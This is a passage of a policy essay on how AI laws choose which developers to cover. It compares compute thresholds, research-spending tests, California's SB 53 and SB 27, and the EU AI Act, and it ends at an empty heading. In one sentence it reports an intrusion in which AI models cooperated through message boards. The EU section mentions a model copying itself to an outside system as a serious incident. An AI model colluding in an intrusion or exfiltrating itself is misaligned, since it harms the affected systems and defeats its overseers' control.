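The best-known forecast is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which projects how much compute developers will use for training and divides it among models of different sizes, following past patterns. Its 90% ranges for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI, extrapolating trends in notable models, expected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and 239 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures would give about 49 in 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for 10^26.

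Events in 2026 cast doubt on both forecasts for 10^26, which assume that developers will keep putting more compute into their models much as they did before. Kaplan now thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26. Outside estimates of training compute are also unreliable. An estimate three times too high, as Nesov's seems to have been for some Claude models, would wrongly put a model of 5 × 10^25 operations above the threshold. But growth in reinforcement learning could still push many models past 10^26.

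Such errors affect the forecast for 10^25 less among the leading models, since a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 would still be above the threshold if the estimate were three times too high. Epoch AI had counted 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and that total would have to grow by between 21 and 79 a year until the end of 2028 to reach Kumar and Manning's range. The lower figure looks easy to reach, given how many models the large companies release. The upper one would require many more companies to start training at this scale.

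Even 300 models would not mean 300 regulated companies, because a laboratory that releases ten models a year needs only one safety framework. Sacks's argument depends much more on the number of new developers than on the number of models, but neither forecast estimates how many new developers there would be.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year, which a regulator could manage. But if the largest run reached 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and miss most of the Claude models of 2026. A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models stable, but it depends on the largest training run, which no longer reliably indicates which model is best.

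### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, makes the practical case for using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed. To regulate only dangerous models, regulators have to identify them, and proper tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive. Without a filter, every new model would need those tests, including thousands that obviously cannot help anyone build a weapon. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford them.

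Transformer also argues that user numbers, observed impact and spending all track a model's performance less closely than compute does. A developer could lie about its compute, but it would have to hide a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars from its own staff and suppliers.

Part of this case is now less convincing. It relied on the observation that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and it assumed that the threshold would rise slowly, so that only a handful of companies would ever have to comply. In 2026 lawmakers are being asked to lower the threshold because strong models now need less compute. The argument about hidden projects is also weaker at 10^25, where a training run costs millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions.

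The argument for using a compute threshold as a filter holds even if the frontier moves far beyond it. The threshold needs to be low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model and high enough to exempt most harmless ones. A threshold of 10^25 still exempts university laboratories, almost all small companies and everyone who only uses AI. It will catch some harmless models, which is acceptable if their developers first face a cheap test and have little more to do after passing it. This is much less acceptable if crossing the threshold triggers every duty at once.

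Transformer also suggested covering dangerous models below the threshold by applying the law to models that either exceed a compute figure or have similar ability to those that do, as an early version of SB 1047 did. Compute would then be sufficient for coverage but not necessary, as in the EU. Neither Anthropic's June test nor AB 1's threshold, as Mowshowitz describes it, includes such an alternative. Both would therefore repeat SB 53's mistake at a lower threshold, by excluding a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations regardless of its ability.

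### Who may change the threshold

Only the legislature can change SB 53's threshold, which is why ARI complains that the act lacks "updateability". SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its compute threshold, and an earlier version of that bill, which the state Senate passed in May 2024, would have adjusted the threshold automatically. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 in 2024. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold a year, the second condition would cover models trained with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations in 2026. But developers would have had to judge for themselves whether their models met that condition, and they could have disagreed in good faith.

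*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, compares definitions in statutes with definitions in agency rules. A legislature gives a definition more democratic authority and makes it harder to challenge in court, but it acts slowly. An agency usually has more technical expertise and can revise its rules more often. Congress can combine the two by setting a general definition and authorising an agency to set the specific number.

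Even a federal agency can take from several months to several years to put a rule into effect. It must normally publish its proposal, take and answer public comments, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule applies. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or waiving some of the steps, and an agency can skip steps if it has good cause.

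American federal courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. They had to for decades under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now interpret the law themselves and follow the agency's reading only as far as they find it persuasive.

A dispute about electric motors shows what changed. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a federal energy-efficiency statute covering "small electric motors" applied to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's decision because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the court would decide which side had the better reading, and the department could lose.

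Suppose Congress covered "frontier models" without giving a number, and the Commerce Department set the threshold at 10^25 operations. A developer whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could argue, much as Sacks does, that a model so far below the largest ones is not at the frontier. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, the department would need the better reading of the term, not just a reasonable one, unless Congress had expressly told it to define the term. Such an instruction largely removes the problem, because the department would then be using a power Congress gave it rather than interpreting what Congress meant.

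The instruction also has to be broad, because if Congress authorises an agency only to update a compute figure, the agency may be unable to switch to capability tests when compute stops being a useful measure. American export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster. The measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

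Too broad an instruction carries a different risk, because the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency. At present Congress need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, but some justices want a stricter rule. The newer major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. A rule that brought hundreds of companies under a licensing law might well be such a matter. Congress could reduce both risks by starting with a figure such as 10^25, stating which dangers the threshold is meant to address, and expressly allowing the agency to change either the number or the measure.

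These doctrines concern federal agencies, so they would not directly limit a California agency with power to update SB 53. The state legislature could grant that power in AB 1. At the federal level, Anthropic's June framework called for an agency to review the coverage criteria every year. But its October draft, as Hashim points out, would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Courts would decide "without deference" to the department whether to block a model. Because the draft would also preempt state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

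## Covering companies by what they spend

A compute threshold needs frequent revision because training methods keep improving. The companies at the frontier change more slowly, and nearly all of them have to spend a lot of money to stay there. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes covering developers by their annual spending on AI research, whatever models they train. Ball later joined the White House's science office and, according to Singer and colleagues, now works at OpenAI. None of the three state laws on frontier AI uses a spending test. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would combine one with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

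### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a law's coverage should depend on characteristics of the company, and that the law should then regulate the company's activities as a whole instead of attaching every duty to a particular model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan start their argument about coverage with the weakness of training compute as a proxy for capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They expected the proxy to get worse if AI systems began to discover more efficient training methods.

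Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which supports the case against compute thresholds. A threshold based on research spending would also count the compute that developers use for experiments, which adds little to any one model's total.

The argument about duties is based on risks that can't be measured by any property of a model. If a developer discovers a much more efficient way to train models and guards it badly, a foreign government could steal the method and use it to build powerful models. Rules about how the developer tests or releases its models would not prevent the theft. Nor would they stop a developer from hiring a saboteur without proper checks, or from quietly abolishing the internal committee meant to catch such problems.

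Other risks involve models but depend on how a company uses them. If a developer uses a model to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the developer's trading strategy, its staff and the other systems it connects to the model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but a company that let them work together would combine the agent's skill with the weaker model's information. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's models cooperated through message boards, makes this worry less speculative than it was in 2025.

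These examples make a good case for company-wide duties but a weaker one for a company-level coverage test. A law could cover any developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and require it to screen staff and protect its training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would bring many of the benefits they want, and they call it a possible intermediate step.

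Changing only the coverage test would achieve much less. If California covered companies by research spending but left the rest of SB 53 alone, firm B, the large company whose biggest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, would become a covered developer. But the framework, transparency reports and incident reports that the law requires would still concern only frontier models, and B has none. To cover B's models, the legislature would have to rewrite those requirements too.

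Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks and insurers. American law regulates a bank largely as a company, with different rules for different sizes, because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug law focuses on the product instead. The manufacturer tests a particular drug over years, and nothing it does afterwards will usually make a pill already on the shelf more dangerous. A widely used AI model is more like the financial product, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. This is less true of models whose weights anyone can download than of models that developers run on their own servers, because a developer can't update or monitor other people's copies.

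Company-wide duties also avoid the need to decide when a modified model requires a new disclosure. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and deciding which modifications are substantial gets harder as developers build products by fine-tuning, combining and connecting existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models, and on how it looked for them. Between those reports, it would disclose only major decisions likely to bring a large gain in ability or a large added risk of severe harm. Someone would still have to judge what counts as major, but that judgement would be about risk rather than whether a model is new or substantially modified.

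They are also wary of regulating uses of AI rather than developers. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered seriously until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. A firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the ad. Such a law would cover far more businesses than a law on frontier developers. Those businesses would also have to find dangers that arise in training and that users can hardly detect, such as a tendency to deceive.

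### The $1 billion test

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer what they call illustrative text for a statute. It defines covered research as work intended to develop or train advanced AI models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. A covered frontier developer is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

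Because planned spending counts, the law would cover a new laboratory from the start of its first billion-dollar year, before it had trained anything. SB 53's revenue test, by contrast, uses only the previous year's revenue. A developer could normally tell from its own budget whether it met a spending test, so the test shares one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

The two tests give quite different results for the four invented firms. Suppose firms A and B each spend $3 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and firm D spends $5 million.

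| Firm | SB 53 now | $1 billion test | What decides it under the $1 billion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $20 billion in revenue, model of 3 × 10^26 operations | All duties | Covered | $3 billion in research spending |
| B: $20 billion in revenue, largest model 8 × 10^25 | No duties | Covered | $3 billion in research spending; the size of its models is irrelevant |
| C: $40 million in revenue, model of 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Covered | $1.2 billion in research spending; its low sales are irrelevant |
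| D: adapts another company's model of 2 × 10^26, using 10^22 operations | Probably none | Not covered | $5 million in research spending |

The spending test handles all four companies more sensibly than SB 53 does. It covers the three with the resources of a frontier laboratory. It also removes the doubt about D, because nobody has to decide whether the original developer's compute counts towards D's total. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a committee added a revenue threshold to an early version of SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Research spending serves that purpose better than revenue, because a startup that spends $1.2 billion a year can afford to write a safety framework.

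But these firms make the test look better than it is, because none of them combines a frontier model with a modest budget. A company that spends $300 million a year on research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has basic duties under SB 53 but would have none under the sample text. Its final training run, like firm C's, would have cost about $140 million, well within its budget. So a $1 billion test used alone would exempt some developers that California covers today. A lower figure would cover more of them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the amount open. They also mention a test that counts only spending on compute, and tests with two conditions, where a company is covered if it meets both or if it meets either one.

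They expect a spending figure to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because research budgets change more slowly than models. They add that legislators without technical training can follow a change in budgets more easily than a change in training methods. Both points seem right, although a fixed dollar figure would still become outdated as salaries and chip purchases grew.

### Why they reject tests of dangerous capability

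A law could ignore both compute and money and cover any developer whose model can do something dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) recommends a version of this, in which Congress would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update the definition regularly. Its reason is that two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

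Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a criterion would reward developers for not testing their models. Suppose a law covers any company that finds its model can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that tests carefully and finds this ability takes on new duties, while a rival that never tests avoids them. The public depends heavily on developers' own research for what it knows about these dangers, so discouraging that research would be especially harmful.

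They also argue that experts disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. One purpose of regulating is to find out, so it makes little sense for the law to apply only after the question is settled. They add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They do accept that a model that clearly shows a highly dangerous ability might reasonably trigger certain duties, if lawmakers write the rule cautiously.

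The argument about incentives is much weaker if the government runs the tests. But the government would then need a right to demand models before release. President Trump's order of June 2026 makes participation voluntary. A compulsory scheme would have to specify whose models the government could demand before any were tested, and it could do so by research spending. Capability could then determine how strict the later duties are.

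### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a spending test with a compute test. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

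Firms A and B would meet both conditions if most of their $3 billion went on frontier work, and D would meet neither on any natural reading. Firm C's coverage is less certain. Lifland and colleagues read the bill as counting research towards the $1 billion only if it concerns models above 10^25 operations. On that reading, if C spent $300 million of its $1.2 billion on smaller models, only $900 million would count and the bill would not cover it.

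Compute therefore enters this test twice, as a condition of its own and in the definition of spending, which brings back the weakness a spending test was supposed to avoid. As methods improve, developers will be able to do more of their serious research on models below 10^25. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could easily escape the bill this way. Counting all spending on general-purpose AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's text does, would close this gap, and the 10^25 condition would still exempt companies that have never trained a large model.

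The disclosure duties concern the company more than any one model. According to White, covered developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing resources between safety research and advancing AI. Lifland and colleagues add that the reports would include employee surveys that ask, among other things, how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic published its 2026 figure for this speedup voluntarily, whereas SB 27 would require regular evidence from every developer it covers.

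Outsiders would have to take the first reports largely on trust. Independent verification would not begin until 1 October 2028, according to Lifland and colleagues, and the regulator could not audit before then. Each developer could also choose its own method of measuring compute, so two companies with the same priorities might publish different figures. Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day or a percentage of global revenue that the bill leaves blank, whichever is greater.

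The bill would also cap the share of compute that these developers devote to frontier research and delay their use of new models in that research. Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support the bill mainly for these limits and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They object chiefly that the limits exempt models below 10^25 FLOP. They think a new model of that size could probably outperform the older, larger models available during a delay of several months, so a developer could use small models for its research instead.

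They also point out that startups could do AI research with a large developer's models, without the delay and without using up any of the developer's allowance. The results might then reach the developer. This would weaken the disclosure rules too, because a report on the developer's own compute would presumably leave out work that a startup did independently.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring SB 27, and Encode is among its co-sponsors. Mowshowitz endorses it because he thinks AI systems could be improving themselves within a year, and he says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier. The limits on research would start on 1 April 2027. A date that early would normally require an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in each house. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes that the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal draft that would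 preempt state laws, could conflict with parts of California's package. Nobody has formally introduced the draft.

### A ballot measure with six tests of scale

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed a more elaborate test. Alexander Oldham first submitted the text to California's Attorney General as a statewide ballot measure in December 2025 and amended it on 5 January 2026. The measure would have required covered companies to plan for and reduce harms including job losses, threats to democracy and loss of human control. It would have covered a company only if the company met three conditions.

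The first was a real presence in California, meaning either its main site for frontier research or at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. The second was scale, which required any two of the following:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
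- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services
- training that used more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees working on AI worldwide.

The third was capability. A new state commission would have set the level of ability at which a system was risky enough to count, and reviewed it at least once a year. Until the commission set that level, a system would have qualified if its training exceeded 10^26 operations, if it could work alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours, or if it could pass professional examinations in three of five fields, including law and medicine.

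Under the scale condition, training compute was neither necessary nor sufficient. Firm B could qualify through its research spending and staff without reaching 10^26 operations, and Firm C through its research spending and compute. This kind of condition is harder to evade than a single threshold, because a company that moved some research off its books would still have its valuation and its employees. But the six tests overlap. A startup that has raised more than $1 billion for AI will often be worth more than $10 billion, so investors' enthusiasm alone could satisfy two of them.

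The other two conditions were easier to escape. A company could have avoided the measure by moving its main laboratory to Seattle and keeping 99 AI staff in California, however many Californians used its products. The interim capability rule was also due to expire 150 days after the commission began work. If the commission had not finished its own definition by then, companies that had already registered would have stayed covered, but there would have been no rule for adding new ones.

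In a January letter, Oldham asked the Attorney General for an official title and summary, which a campaign needs before it can collect signatures. The measure has not become law and apparently never reached the ballot.

### How well company-level tests survive the objections

Bommasani and colleagues' objection that a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model has a parallel in banking. Their report cites the rule that American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Silicon Valley Bank was below that threshold, with about $209 billion at the end of 2022, but when it collapsed the following March, regulators were worried enough to protect all of its deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

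The most serious problem for a $1 billion spending test is newcomers that can build strong models for less. The first company to develop a new ability pays for years of experiments, many of which fail, but a later one can copy what worked. The Center for Data Innovation lists several ways to derive a smaller model from a strong one, including distillation, pruning (removing parameters) and quantization (storing them less precisely). A company with a budget of $200 million might therefore build a model that would have led the world a year earlier. The spending test would miss that company, and a compute threshold might too.

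Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the most advanced models will still pose distinctive risks, which society will need to understand whatever happens with less advanced models. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they think company-level regulation will remain necessary but may not be enough. If few enough companies behind the frontier have dangerous systems, they suggest a second framework for those companies. Otherwise, they favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, though they admit they have no very good answer.

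Their reply is persuasive for disclosure, whose main purpose is to reveal new dangers, because those will probably appear first at companies with huge budgets. It is much less persuasive for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer if another company built a similar one a year earlier. AB 1's $100 million threshold for its heavier tier would cover the $200 million newcomer if the newcomer's model also passed 10^25 operations.

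Companies could also try to hide their spending. The sample text applies to any "individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, so a group could divide $1.8 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries and keep each below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Banking regulators look for common control, for example, and courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners. They add that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so bad-faith evasion should be obvious. A legislature could also count affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 does with their revenue.

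That would not reach independent startups. If a developer pays one to do research, the payment should count as the developer's spending under the sample text, but it might not under SB 27, which counts compute and staff pay. A startup that funds the research with its investors' money and later sells the results to the developer would probably fall outside both.

Research spending can be hard to calculate even for a company that reports honestly. Suppose a company buys $4 billion of chips and uses half of them for research. It would record $2 billion in research spending if it counted the full cost at purchase, or $400 million a year if it spread the cost over five years. The sample text does not specify which method is right, and a company that designs its own chips would also have to put a price on them. Auditors are familiar with disputes like this, but not with disputes over what counts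 as training compute.

An American company could not avoid coverage by moving research abroad, because the sample text counts spending anywhere in the world. Foreign developers are harder to cover, partly because a given sum buys more research where engineers are paid less. A state can regulate a Chinese company that offers its model in the state, but it may struggle to obtain the company's accounts. Compute thresholds have much the same problem, because the training records are also abroad.

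A spending test that counts only research on general-purpose models would mostly exempt the large companies in other industries that worried Bommasani and colleagues. The sample text would probably not cover a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software, since a driving system can't do a wide range of intellectual tasks. It would, however, cover a company that spent $1.1 billion on a mediocre chatbot. Wrongly covering that company would do little harm under a disclosure law, since even a compliance cost of $5 million a year would add less than half a percent to its research budget. The mistake would matter more in a licensing law, where SB 27's extra condition, that a company must have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, would help to exempt companies with nothing powerful to license.

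Some critics argue the opposite, that rules for frontier companies favour those companies by shaping the market around them. Mowshowitz expects this complaint about AB 1 and SB 27. He replies that both would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. A high spending threshold supports his reply, since a startup below it would have no compliance costs.

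A spending test would cover a large open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its models, in the same way as any other developer. The law could require it to test the model and protect it from theft before release. Afterwards the company can't withdraw the copies or see what people do with them, so regulators mostly lose continuous monitoring, the main advantage of regulating a company as if it were a bank. Oldham's measure dealt with this by exempting models released under a fully open licence but requiring the developer to assess the risks before releasing the weights. The small firms that later adapted such a model, like firm D, would have had no duties under the measure or the $1 billion test, even if one of them had removed the model's safeguards.

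## The EU AI Act: duties for all general-purpose models and more for the largest

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers regardless of their revenue or spending. Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has basic duties, and a company whose model poses systemic risk has heavier ones. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

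The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom the Commission thinks the rules cover. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, though they don't bind companies or courts. A provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even if the model is free or the provider is outside the EU. Purely internal use can count as putting a model on the market if it is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

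### What each tier owes

| Duty | Who owes it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing, compute and energy use | Every provider, unless the model qualifies as open source and poses no systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |
| Information about the model's abilities and limits | Same as above | Companies that build products on the model |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Every provider | The Act does not require publication |
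| A summary of the content used for training | Every provider | The public |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing, and the assessment and reduction of systemic risk | Providers of models with systemic risk | Mainly the AI Office |
| Reports of serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Security for the model and the hardware it runs on | Providers of models with systemic risk | Mainly the AI Office |

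The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, can see far more information than California's authorities can. But the public gets less information under the Act than under SB 53, because providers have to publish only the training summary.

The heavier duties also demand more than SB 53's. California holds large developers only to the frameworks they write themselves, but the EU requires them to assess and reduce the risk, so a company that follows a weak plan can still break EU law. The EU also defines incidents more broadly, and the guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself to an outside system, even if nobody is hurt.

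### How a model enters the basic tier

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, but gives no numerical threshold. The guidelines add an indicative criterion that the model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 operations. At six operations per parameter for each token, that allows about 17 trillion tokens. The computation would cost around $70,000 at the price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024.

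A weather model trained with 10^24 operations is outside the rules because it can't generate any of these outputs. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets both parts of the criterion, but the guidelines exclude it because it does only one narrow task. Conversely, the guidelines cover an unusually general model even if it was trained with less than 10^23 operations.

This tier barely depends on compute. The legal test is whether a model is general-purpose, and compute is only evidence of that. The compute threshold is also so low that it exempts students and hobbyists but hardly any company that trains a language model from scratch to sell. None of the four basic duties depends on how powerful the model is.

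Compute still matters in practice because a company can calculate it easily and there is no agreed test of generality. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may switch to other criteria. Its consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples of smaller models, built for research by academic and other non-commercial groups, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

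That choice may work less well over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that required 10^23 operations in July 2025 required about 10^22 by late 2026. The exception for unusually general small models would then have to cover models that are no longer unusual. The Commission can revise the guidelines without changing the Act, so this problem is easier to fix than a number in a California statute.

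### The presumption at 10^25 and how to rebut it

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider should estimate its compute before the main training run starts, and if it expects to pass the threshold, it has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might use 1.04 × 10^25.

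The guidelines settle several questions that SB 53 leaves open. A developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train a larger model from which it distils a smaller one, to run experiments that only teach its staff something, or to generate synthetic data that anyone can access. If a model takes 7 × 10^24 operations to train, and its private synthetic data took another 4 × 10^24 to generate, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Publishing the data would reduce the total to 7 × 10^24, and the presumption would no longer apply. Few companies would give their data to competitors for that reason alone, but one that releases its models openly might have planned to publish it anyway.

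To rebut the presumption, a provider must show that its model, exceptionally, lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Actual or forecast benchmark results are the most obvious evidence. Safeguards are not suitable evidence because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses a risk that someone must keep managing. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end from that point, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

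David Sacks complained that a threshold of 10^25 would cover companies far from the frontier. The Act partly addresses this, because a software company that trains a mediocre model with 1.4 × 10^25 operations can ask to leave the heavier tier. Neither Anthropic's framework nor AB 1 appears to allow such a request. The company's case should also get stronger as its model ages, because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a level of ability that changes over time. But the provider of an ageing model that is still dangerous would also have a better case for dropping its precautions, a drawback that Toner and Fist identified in definitions of this kind.

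Firms A, B and C from the earlier comparison have all trained models with more than 10^25 operations, so all three would start in the heavier tier if they offered those models in the EU. This includes firm B, which has no duties under SB 53, and firm C, whose low revenue doesn't affect its tier.

Revenue affects only the fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A and B each have $20 billion in revenue, so each could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For C, 3% would be only $1.2 million, so its maximum is €15 million.

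### Firms that modify someone else's model

The Act does not specify when a company that adapts an existing model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations when the original model poses systemic risk.

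Firm D fine-tunes an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a third of which is about 6.7 × 10^25. The table shows what happens at three sizes of modification, with costs calculated at Heim and Koessler's price.

| Compute D uses | Rough cost | If D knows the original's compute | If D can neither learn nor estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $7,000 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
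| 5 × 10^24 | $3.5 million | Not a provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| 7 × 10^25 | $49 million | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk |

With 10^22 operations, D is far below both thresholds. The Act is much clearer here than SB 53, under which a court might still attribute the original developer's compute to D. In the middle row, a firm that doesn't know the original model's training compute faces a threshold 20 times lower than a firm that does. This should rarely be a problem with open models, since their developers usually publish enough about model size and training data for a rough estimate.

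If D becomes a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only its own changes. But it must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that these duties seem to apply even when the original model predates August 2025, as long as the modification doesn't. D might then have to comply before the original developer, which has until August 2027.

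Compute is a poor guide if D's purpose is to strip out the model's safeguards, because that can take very little training and still make the model much more dangerous. The legal test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute is not the only possible trigger. According to the European Commission's FAQ, however, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third compute threshold. The Commission could probably still pursue D, but D could cite the FAQ in its defence.

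The original developer also bears some responsibility. The Commission chose the one-third rule partly because a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and plan for them before releasing the weights. Far more firms adapt models than train them, so the one-third rule probably keeps more companies out of the Act's model rules than the 10^23 threshold does.

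### Open-source models

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

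The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use or requires large companies to get a separate licence doesn't qualify. The provider also can't make money from access, for example by offering the model only on its own website, with advertisements. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so the original developer of the model that D adapted owes every duty in the Act.

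### The Code of Practice

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in summer 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

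A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. It must report to the AI Office on how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also treat a signatory's commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. The safety chapter is therefore formally voluntary, but a large developer that rejects it must show that its own approach is adequate.

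Some of the code's requirements concern the company more than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, under which a provider must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy risk culture. Ball and Ramakrishnan want company-wide duties like these, but in Europe whether a company is covered depends on its model.

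### The first months of enforcement

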